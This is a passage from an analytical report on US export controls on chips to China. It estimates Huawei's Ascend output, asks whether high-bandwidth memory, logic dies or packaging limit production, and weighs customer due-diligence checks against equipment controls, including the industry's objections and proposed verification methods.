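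Licensing policy also affects how many shipments count as violations. GlobalFoundries' shipments to SJ Semiconductor were illegal only for the customer without a licence. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. After such a change, a supplier can break the law by shipping the same product to the same buyer that it could legally supply before.

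Some of the most damaging diversions may never appear in BIS's penalty figures. If a customer deceives a foundry that has taken every required step, BIS may have no case against the foundry, and the customer may be beyond the reach of US courts. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, but a listing is not a penalty, so the diversion to Huawei has so far added nothing to those figures.

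## Which controls have limited China's output of AI chips?

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has probably been the tightest limit on China's output of advanced AI processors in 2026. Chinese foundries can make more logic dies than Chinese companies can pair with HBM. The US control on HBM therefore probably limits the number of processors more than any other rule, while the equipment controls mainly make each processor weaker. Both conclusions depend on outside models, because Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, does not publish its output.

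### How many processors does Huawei make?

| Source | Year | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs | Supply-chain model |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs | Supply-chain model |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 Ascends | Supply-chain model |
| IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs, by implication | Insiders' account of Huawei's plans |
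| IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Insiders' account of Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Forecast from Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends | Model of each source of memory |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of two. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C processors in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half Patel and colleagues' figure. They also rejected a reported total of 200,000 Ascends as far too low.

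Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that studies trends in AI computing, agrees with Patel and colleagues about 2025, but its estimate is not fully independent because it uses the same count of 13 million foreign HBM stacks and their firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese memory capacity. Its 2026 total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. However, half of that total comes from another reported plan, for Huawei to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR processors. If Huawei misses that target, the estimate is too high.

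The two forecasts for 2026 are closer than they look because they count different sets of processors. Patel and colleagues counted only those with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that group at about 240,000, but also counts 430,000 processors with stockpiled foreign memory, 80,000 with HBM smuggled during 2026, and the 750,000 950PR processors, which don't use HBM.

Huawei's output has also grown less in computing power than in units. Epoch AI measures processors in "H100 equivalents", their peak arithmetic speed relative to that of NVIDIA's H100, a processor from 2022. From its figures, a 910C works out to about 0.8 H100 equivalents and either version of the newer 950 to about 0.5. If Patel and colleagues are right about Huawei's mix of processors in 2025, its output in 2026 rose by almost 90 percent in units but by only about half in computing power, to 880,000 H100 equivalents. NVIDIA's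 output for the year is about 23 million H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of Chinese-made AI computing power to Huawei. The national total would then be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and smaller designers sharing the other 20 percent.

### Calculating the limit

A processor needs both logic dies and memory, so whichever runs out first sets the limit:

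Logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per processor × packaging yield

Memory limit = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per processor × packaging yield

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 complete dies of this size. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of processors survive packaging.

SMIC's yield is the least certain input. In an illustration from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. If defects are randomly distributed, yield falls exponentially with die area, so at the same defect rate only about 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, or about 14 per wafer.

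Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. They put SMIC's total capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. (They write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size even before losses, so they probably meant per year.) At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make about 3.5 million good dies a year, enough for 1.4 million finished 910Cs.

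For memory, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the foreign stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025, leaving 2.8 million. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. The table is generous to Huawei because it assumes that Huawei gets all of CXMT's stacks and that they fit the 910C.

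| Supply | Logic limit (910Cs) | Memory limit (910Cs) | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stocks alone: 2.9 million TSMC dies and 10.4 million HBM stacks | 1.16 million | 1.04 million | Memory, narrowly |
| 2026: SMIC dies, leftover foreign HBM and Chinese HBM | 1.4 million | 480,000 | Memory |
| One year of SMIC dies and Chinese HBM at the 2026 rate | 1.4 million | 200,000 | Memory |
| One year of SMIC dies and seven times as much Chinese HBM | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | Neither |

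The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo would have been enough for slightly more processors than Huawei's share of the foreign memory would have been.

For 2026, the gap is wide enough that even large errors in the estimates would not close it. Logic would become the tighter limit only if the yield of logic dies fell from 18 percent to about 6 percent, or if SMIC gave Huawei fewer than 7,000 wafers a month.

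Some analysts put more weight on fabrication. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC on equivalent processes. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar production at TSMC. A slow production line can still have a high annual output, but added capacity takes longer to raise that output. Most of the processors Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when its capacity was smaller. The calculation allows for this because it uses 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

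### What happens as foreign memory runs out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of that year. They estimated that a memory shortage cut Huawei's 2025 output from a possible 1.175 million Ascend chips to 805,000.

Epoch AI's later estimate of the leftover stock casts some doubt on this. If Huawei still had 2.8 million stacks at the end of 2025, it had enough memory for another 280,000 910Cs that year. It may have saved the memory for 2026 because it knew no more was coming. Otherwise, something else, such as SMIC's slow production or a lack of packaging capacity, was already limiting its output.

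Huawei responded to the HBM shortage by redesigning its products. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR probably uses a memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. The processor has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. Huawei markets it for reading chatbot users' prompts, because this takes less bandwidth than writing the answers. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT. The HBM control has therefore also led to a less versatile product, an effect that a count of processors does not show.

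Chinese HBM is arriving slowly. Epoch AI estimates that there will be 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the HBM capacity forecast for each year only at the end of that year, and that turning a memory wafer into a finished processor takes five months. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be about four times as high.

Even the cautious figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei sells HBM under its own brand but has not said who makes it.

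Earlier that month, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarised an investigation by The Information, which reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Smugglers were bringing it into China attached to weak processors, a method that Patel and colleagues had described in 2025 and believed had stopped. Both Korean companies said they comply with export rules. The investigation relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, so it is better evidence of scarcity than of how much memory gets through.

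Epoch AI estimates how much HBM was smuggled, but calls its figure speculative. It treats unusually high revenue at two distributors as sales of smuggled HBM and converts that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. If the distributors charged more, the same revenue would represent less memory. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

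Rising processor prices are also evidence of a memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. But HBM is scarce worldwide, so export controls explain only part of the increase. According to Epoch AI, even NVIDIA is considering using less memory in a future processor.

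Memory could stop being the tightest limit around 2028. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Epoch AI, forecasts that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If wafer starts grow steadily between those dates and supply lags them by five months, China's 2028 HBM supply would come from about seven times as many wafers as its 2026 supply, roughly the increase needed to match 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. The change could come later, because SMIC could give Huawei more wafers by then and other Chinese designers will want more of the memory.

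Even then, Huawei would remain far behind NVIDIA. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1 percent of NVIDIA's output.

### Is packaging the real limit?

Some Chinese brokers consider packaging the main constraint. The March 2026 industry report that Wilcox cites argued that "advanced packaging and testing will determine the upper limit of computing power supply". Two months earlier, Liu and Chen (2026), in *先进封装量价齐升，测试设备景气上行*, wrote for the brokerage Dongguan Securities that Chinese packagers' lines were full and that several had raised prices. A shortage would produce both effects, but Liu and Chen were describing the packaging industry as a whole, and lines can be full of phone and car chips without AI processors waiting for space.

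The accounts of SJ Semiconductor, the packager in the GlobalFoundries case, are more useful because it dominates the relevant market. In 2024 it earned about 85 percent of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a brokerage's digest of the company's prospectus. Its mainland competitors, including the much larger packagers JCET and Tongfu, shared the other 15 percent.

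盛合晶微's revenue from packages with several dies rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion yuan in 2024, and reached 1.78 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, this revenue rose only 2.6 percent from a year earlier, according to the company's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026).

Other details suggest that SJ Semiconductor was short of inputs, although a packager with full lines and no room to expand could also report flat revenue. The half-year report states that core materials for multi-die packages were in tight supply. It doesn't name them, but they could include HBM, substrates or interposers. It also lists a lack of advanced foundry capacity among the factors that could reduce demand for packaging, and warns that the company might not find enough orders for its new plants. Chen and Li report that the company cut its prices in 2024 to win more business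 from its main customers, which a packager has little reason to do when customers are competing for its capacity.

The flat revenue also fits Epoch AI's estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends with HBM in 2025 and will make about 750,000 in 2026. Almost all the growth in Ascend output comes from the 950PR, whose memory appears to sit too far from the logic dies to share an interposer with them. The comparison is loose because SJ Semiconductor's revenue includes work for other customers, and the company charges less when some customers supply their own interposers.

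By a rough estimate, Huawei would need 3,600 packaging wafers a month to package the 480,000 910Cs that memory supply allows in 2026. This assumes an 80 percent packaging yield and about 14 interposers per wafer. SJ Semiconductor can mass-produce interposers of the size assumed here, roughly 2,570 square millimetres, which is about three times the largest area that a lithography machine exposes at once. According to Chen and Li, one of SJ Semiconductor's expansion projects will add 16,000 wafers a month when finished. Some of that capacity is for phone chips, but if all of it were used for large processors, it could package more than 2 million a year.

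SJ Semiconductor's total revenue more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 6.5 billion yuan, according to 华金证券's *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026). In May and June 2026, the company began building two more plants at a combined cost of 19.8 billion yuan.

Much less is known about Tongfu and JCET. Wilcox reports that Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" packaging for chips with several dies, but the company gave no figures. Patel and colleagues say both companies are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies into HBM. So packaging could limit China's supply of memory even if SJ Semiconductor has enough capacity for the finished processors.

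Packaging will matter more in the next few years. Huawei plans for its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. According to Epoch AI, most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) reports that it has developed a process for packages six times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, but it has not begun mass production. TSMC's equivalent figure is 5.5 in 2026, and it plans to reach 14 in 2028. SJ Semiconductor's claim to match the world's leaders therefore does not hold for the largest packages.

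Export controls do little to slow chip bonding in China because they don't cover most bonders. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at the bonder maker Besi rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

### How much credit does each control deserve?

The HBM control is the most likely to have reduced the number of AI processors China makes. China had a large foreign supply of HBM before the control and has since had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling and a small domestic supply. China's requests in trade talks in 2025 support this. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked the United States to relax the restrictions on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

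The control on high-bandwidth memory took more than a year to have its full effect, because BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of this memory to China that month. After packaging losses, that is enough for about 700,000 Ascend 910C chips, nearly as many Ascend chips as Huawei made in all of 2025.

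Patel and colleagues also estimate that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. The estimate probably overstates the effect of the memory control. Five million 910Cs would need at least 40 million HBM stacks, three times the whole foreign stockpile, while NVIDIA and others are competing for the same memory. At an 18 percent yield, they would also need more wafers than SMIC's entire advanced capacity could produce.

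Equipment controls affect memory as well as logic, because CXMT needs advanced machines to make HBM. But CXMT stockpiled equipment in 2024, was not on the Entity List in September 2025, and could still buy Japanese machines for etching the vertical connections through its dies. Even without controls, CXMT would have needed time to learn to make HBM, and nobody has separated that delay from the one caused by missing equipment.

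The effect of equipment controls is clearer in Huawei's logic dies. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for NVIDIA's newest processors fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei also gave up performance in each processor by reducing the area of each logic die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because SMIC's yields on large dies were so poor. At the defect rate used above, a wafer produces about 50 good dies of the smaller size and 14 of the larger.

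Customer checks have contributed less to the current shortage. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make, or ten months of production at 20,000 a month. The failure of the earlier checks therefore gave SMIC most of a year to expand. TSMC's supply ended three months before BIS issued the due-diligence rule. The rule may have prevented a repeat, but production figures don't measure orders that Huawei never placed or that foundries refused.

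As long as memory limits Huawei's output more than dies do, Huawei would gain little from more dies of the same quality but would benefit from better ones. In 2026 NVIDIA's processors provide about 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so a front company that obtained dies from a newer TSMC process could help Huawei get more computing power from each HBM stack. The memory shortage therefore gives Huawei a stronger reason to deceive foundries.

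Some causes of China's chip output cannot be separated from the controls. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes the two companies' expected gains at home to both geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance. Chinese policy and US restrictions on NVIDIA's sales both created demand for Huawei's processors. That demand makes it worthwhile for SMIC, CXMT and SJ Semiconductor to build plants they might not otherwise have built. China's main state chip fund also invested $2 billion in CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. Output can rise quickly while the controls are working, because the restrictions make processors more profitable to sell as well as harder to produce.

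## What does each approach catch, miss and cost?

Only a customer check can catch a disguised order at a foreign foundry. Limiting what Chinese plants make at home requires the controls on equipment and memory. The two approaches also rely on different companies to detect violations and do different amounts of damage when they fail.

| Test | Customer checks | Controls on equipment, materials and memory |
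|---|---|---|
| Who has the information? | The customer knows the real buyer. The foundry knows the process and the die area. The packager knows the finished package. | The supplier knows what the item can do. The buyer knows how it will use it. |
| How many companies must BIS watch? | A few foundries and dozens of packagers, but any number of designers | Five toolmakers with most of the market and three main HBM makers, but many suppliers of parts and materials |
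| How fast can the rules change? | Within days | Within days or weeks in US law, but often after many months in allied law |
| What does a missed violation cost? | A stock of dies, which grows until someone notices | Extra output for as long as the machine runs |
| What does a false alarm cost? | A delayed or lost chip order | A lost machine sale, and often years of parts and servicing |
| How much do allies matter? | They can help trace owners, but BIS can bind foreign foundries through their US tools | A great deal, because Japan and the Netherlands license many of the machines |

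### What sellers can verify

In October 2022 BIS moved towards country-wide controls with limits based on what a technology can do. Alan Estevez, who then headed the agency, called this "more durable and effective" than relying only on named organisations and case-by-case licensing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. The argument works well for an EUV scanner, because ASML knows the machine's wavelength whoever the customer claims to be. It works less well for an immersion scanner that BIS restricts only for some buyers, because ASML must find out what the buyer's plant makes.

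The manufacturing process and the transistor count give customer checks a similarly firm basis, but neither identifies the final buyer.

BIS can change either kind of rule quickly, because export controls are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. It filed the November 2026 rule three days before the rule took effect. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 took effect on one day's notice, and its ownership checks fell hardest on small and medium-sized companies without sophisticated compliance programmes, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). Allied governments move more slowly. Japan's equipment controls began nine months after the US rules of October 2022, and the delay gave Chinese plants time to buy equipment.

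### An illustration of repeated attempts

A simple model shows why a good customer check can still fail. The numbers are invented, except where they come from earlier estimates. Suppose foundries catch each disguised order 90 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

If each order is for 100,000 dies, the expected loss is 100,000 dies times the number of attempts times the chance of missing each one.

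| Chance of catching each order | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Expected number of successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 1 | 100,000 dies |
| 95% | 40% | 0.5 | 50,000 dies |
| 99% | 10% | 0.1 | 10,000 dies |

Suppose a toolmaker wrongly ships a set of machines that lets a Chinese plant process another 1,000 wafers a month. At 14 good dies per wafer, the earlier estimate for Huawei's 910C, the plant gains 168,000 dies a year. The added output exceeds the 100,000 dies of a diverted order after about seven months and totals 1.68 million dies over ten years.

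On these numbers, an extra hour of checking does more good when spent on chipmaking equipment than on packagers' customers. But the result depends on the size of the order, and a single customer that orders repeatedly can do as much damage as a large shipment of equipment. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies through Sophgo, which the same extra capacity would take 17 years to produce.

The model also assumes that the machines are what the plant lacks. A scanner adds no output if the plant is short of etchers, and a plant that loses access to spare parts may not run for the full ten years. Old dies also lose value as better ones appear. If a die's value falls by 30 percent a year, ten years of output is worth as much as 3.2 years of output at today's value, or about 544,000 dies.

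If ten front companies each have a 10 percent chance of getting an order past foundries, one order will get through on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all ten companies use the same trick, foundries may catch all of them or none. The chance that any order gets through then falls to 10 percent, but a success lets through all ten orders instead of just one or a few.

Under the model, customer checks should concentrate on large orders from new customers. Halving the size of a new customer's first orders reduces the expected loss as much as halving the number of lies that the checks miss, provided the customer can't order twice as often. A foundry could ship small batches until it has traced some of the finished processors to their users. Strict equipment controls are most useful for machines that a plant needs to make advanced chips and cannot buy elsewhere.

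Stricter checks also stop more honest customers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are disguised. A check that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly stops 5 percent of the rest would stop nine disguised orders and about 50 honest ones. A stricter check that catches 95 percent but wrongly stops 10 percent would stop about 100 more honest orders for each additional disguised one. That may be worthwhile for orders of 100,000 large dies, but it is hard to justify for a few hundred small ones.

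### The industry's case against the due-diligence rule

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, made a similar complaint in comments to BIS that March. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, such a chip could cover up to 100 square millimetres. CSIS also found that the rule affects harmless chips at the 16/14-nanometre node, because a foundry may be unable to export a chip without performance information from an accepted source.

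If the limit of 10 billion transistors applied to each die, a customer could put four dies with 9 billion each into one package and exceed the present limit of 30 billion. If it applied to the package, the foundry would still have to investigate the packaging, so the exemption would save little work. The association's fallback proposal is better. It would exclude chips that have HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections designed to join one die to another. But a foundry would have to look for those connections in the design, which some contracts forbid.

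The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It argued that a foundry fixes each die's transistor count before shipping it, which reduces the risk that someone will later package it into a more powerful chip. That doesn't address BIS's concern, because a packager can join several dies without changing any of them. A stronger argument for the exemption is that each design usually yields only a few hundred dies. The association suggested a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. A customer that took 600 dies every month would receive 7,200 a year, a tiny number compared with Huawei's diverted supply. BIS would also need an annual limit, or a buyer could use many front companies and many runs.

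Its strongest request concerns test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. The foundry sends them to a packager and gets them back, so no customer can lie about them. BIS could exempt these chips with little risk if the foundry counted the chips it got back.

#### Problems with counting transistors

One of the association's practical objections to the transistor count was that BIS did not say whether to include "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but fill unused parts of a die to help the manufacturing steps work evenly. This matters only for chips near the limit, because an estimate from the die's area ignores what the transistors do. Excluding dummy transistors would help an honest designer whose chip is just over the limit, but the foundry would then have to determine which ones are dummies.

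A second objection, from the association, is that an accurate attestation is "impossible" before the packager receives the dies, because the packager has only a plan at that point. BIS could ask for one statement about the plan before shipment and another about the finished product afterwards. It already requires a count after packaging for some HBM exports.

The association also pointed out that a company that only tests chips cannot verify the count, although BIS's definition of an OSAT and its application rules do not exclude such companies. It wanted BIS to approve only companies that package or assemble chips, which would make the attestations more reliable.

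#### BIS's reasons and the cost of compliance

When it issued the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it partly as a response to companies that had asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip. BIS argued that "bright-line rules" would help foundries identify risky orders, and that having only foundries report would keep the burden "minimal".

BIS's figures for that burden cover little more than paperwork. It expected 1,704 additional submissions to take 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but not to trace a customer's owners through several countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association didn't estimate the cost either, so neither side has shown how large it is.

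Some companies have also been more cautious than the rule required. CSIS mentions reports that TSMC and other foundries stopped shipping orders for packaging at Chinese plants, even those owned by an approved OSAT, although the note does not exclude such plants. A foundry may prefer losing a modest order to risking another case like Sophgo's.

CSIS warns that unapproved packagers could lose all their business in chips at 16/14 nanometres and below, except for chips whose designer is approved or authorised. The association feared that US companies' overseas subsidiaries would lose business to foreign packagers if the subsidiaries did not share their parents' approved status. That would hurt the US companies but not necessarily weaken the control, because a foreign packager's attestation can replace the subsidiary's only if BIS has approved that packager.

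### Small designers and Korean companies

Since November 2026, the cost has fallen more heavily on small designers in certain countries. According to 이, small firms without approved status were the main users of the two packaging routes. Large designers such as NVIDIA and Apple are unaffected because they are already on the approved list.

Approval takes time, which is partly why the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed the application deadline in April 2026. It expected the extension to bring in 75 more applications, which companies submit as advisory opinions. Timura and Toussaint describe long delays in export licensing more generally. A delay of several months can hurt a small designer with one product and limited cash more than a rejected order hurts a large company.

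US companies' foreign subsidiaries may face a related problem. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil exempts chips destined for companies with US headquarters if the exporter files reports. But 이 writes that designers in those countries cannot use the packaging routes unless they have approved or authorised status. In 2025 the association had asked BIS to extend a US parent's approved status to its wholly owned subsidiaries, and BIS's answer now matters more to an American company with a design subsidiary in Singapore.

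Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's original list are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their attestations no longer help customers from the restricted places, so 이 expects them and Samsung's foundry to lose orders. In Taiwan, analysts cited in SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* expect more short-term uncertainty but little effect on the chip industry. They think TSMC and the packager ASE will benefit from their compliance records. Both reports are forecasts made soon after the announcement. Each company's outcome will depend on how many of its customers already have approved or authorised status.

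*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) links the growing compliance burden to BIS's emphasis on enforcement and its reduced engagement with industry. This is a particular problem for customer checks, because companies must understand the rules to make thousands of judgements about individual orders. A few large toolmakers can employ specialists to classify their machines, whereas a small designer may be dealing with export law for the first time.

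### The case against equipment controls

The equivalent complaint about equipment controls is that they reduce the sales that pay for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association says its industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad and spends about 20 percent of revenue on research and development. A company that kept to that 20 percent would spend $200 million less on research and development for every $1 billion in annual sales it lost.

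The five leading toolmakers had $38 billion in sales in China in 2024. If they lost that much in sales each year and spent 20 percent of revenue on research, their research budgets would fall by $7.6 billion a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because 20 percent is an average for the chip industry and other customers would buy some of the machines.

Foreign competitors can also take the sales. The association warns that customers are replacing US technology with products outside US jurisdiction, and it asked the government to study the extent of this shift. Tokyo Electron's growing sales to restricted Chinese companies support the warning. When a Japanese machine replaces an American one, the US company loses the sale and the Chinese plant still gets its equipment. This is an argument against controls that allies do not match, rather than against equipment controls in general,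 and the association asks for coordination with other supplier countries.

Coordinating with allies is politically difficult. A Dutch or Japanese government that adopts US limits gives up sales by its companies, partly to protect an American lead in AI. BIS has kept these governments' cooperation by exempting many of their exporters from US licensing, which leaves gaps for Chinese buyers. Removing the exemptions could close some of those gaps but might end the cooperation.

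Customer checks can cause similar friction. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might downgrade the US export-control status of countries that tolerated evasion. Singapore and Malaysia therefore face pressure over companies that they may find as hard to identify as TSMC did.

A badly drawn technical limit can also burden harmless products. The association complained that the control on software for designing packages with several dies could cover general engineering programs for consumer electronics. It asked BIS to limit the entry to "specially designed" software, arguing that BIS had left those words out by mistake. In its explanation, BIS mentions adding them only to a neighbouring paragraph, 3D992.a, so the omission may have been deliberate, but that would not answer the complaint that the entry is too broad.

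Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation. CSIS's study of the due-diligence rule takes a similar view of customer checks, comparing export controls to "speed bumps." It also warns that tariffs on allied chipmakers would weaken the group of countries the controls depend on.

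### Can one approach replace the other?

For a Chinese buyer, foreign and domestic foundries are alternative sources of dies. If the United States blocks only the foreign source, the buyer has more reason to invest in domestic plants. If it blocks only the domestic source, each die from a foreign foundry becomes more valuable, and the buyer can justify spending more on front companies and concealment. The two kinds of control are therefore complements, because success with one increases the pressure on the other.

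The HBM control affects both sources of dies, because a processor needs memory wherever its dies come from. But if a front company has its processors packaged in Taiwan, the memory leaves Taiwan inside the finished product, so the customer check has to stop both the dies and the memory.

Customer checks can also serve as a backup. If Chinese HBM production catches up around 2028, each diverted die could again yield an additional processor. A government that relaxed its customer checks during the memory shortage would have to rebuild them when they mattered most.

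The two approaches compete for BIS's limited staff, because an engineer who reviews applications from packagers has less time to assess etchers. This constraint favours checks that private companies can carry out.

### Proposals for better checks

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose several methods that they think the government could introduce within about a year. They rely heavily on private companies because they expect BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress approves its requested budget. They rated how hard each method is to evade using their own judgement, not tests. Most of the methods are meant for finished AI processors, so they would help less against a disguised order for dies.

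| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Against smuggled processors | Against a disguised die order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper checks on owners and managers | Medium | Useful before a sale | Useful if records show the real owner |
| Independent audits of customer checks | Medium | Useful against careless sellers | Useful against careless foundries |
| On-site inspections | High | Strong if inspectors test the equipment | Useful at packaging plants |
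| Random requests to return chips | High | Strong | Little use |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | Strong once the chip is running | Little use |

#### Checking where chips are

Location checks use a chip's response time to work out how far away it could be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip's software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for NVIDIA's H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own.

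A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Faster network links or control of a trusted server could make it seem closer to its approved location. The method also can't find chips in a warehouse or in transit. More fundamentally, the chip's designer has to build in the key and the software. NVIDIA can do this for its own products, but a front company ordering dies for Huawei would have no reason to.

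Random return requests also miss chips that nobody registered. BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners, select some serial numbers at random, and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as a US embassy. The more chips BIS requests, the more likely it is to detect a secret sale. If a company has secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips and BIS asks for 20, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88 percent. The burden on owners seems manageable, because data centres already replace some faulty chips.

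#### Auditing the companies that check

Independent audits would apply more directly to foundries. Auditors accredited by BIS would check that an exporter had investigated its customers properly, and BIS software would compare the auditors' reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that the exporter had left out. BIS has no accreditation system yet. Such an audit might have found GlobalFoundries' data-entry error, but it would probably not have exposed Sophgo if TSMC had followed its procedures and believed a plausible customer. Auditors also need some independence from the exporters that pay them.

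Inspections work better when auditors examine the goods as well as the documents. Avellar and Grunewald cite the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels. At a packaging plant, an auditor could X-ray a random sample of finished packages and compare the number of dies in each with the packager's attestation. This would catch a packager that reported one die and assembled two, but not a customer that lied about the final buyer.

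BIS can also make verification a condition of a licence. Under the January 2026 policy for some chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such conditions help only when someone applies for a licence, and a front company posing as an ordinary customer tries to avoid applying.

#### Sharing information about customers

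Sharing customer data could make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies exchange warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Foundries could do the same when they refuse a suspicious order. In the earlier model, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If the first refusal exposed the whole network of front companies, that chance would fall to 10 percent. If each refusal had only a 50 percent chance of exposing the network, it would fall to about 18 percent.

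That improvement depends on finding what the front companies have in common, such as an owner, a manager or a chip design. Foundries would need legal protection to share this information, since they compete with each other and promise customers confidentiality. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, because an honest start-up that one foundry wrongly reported could lose access to all of them.
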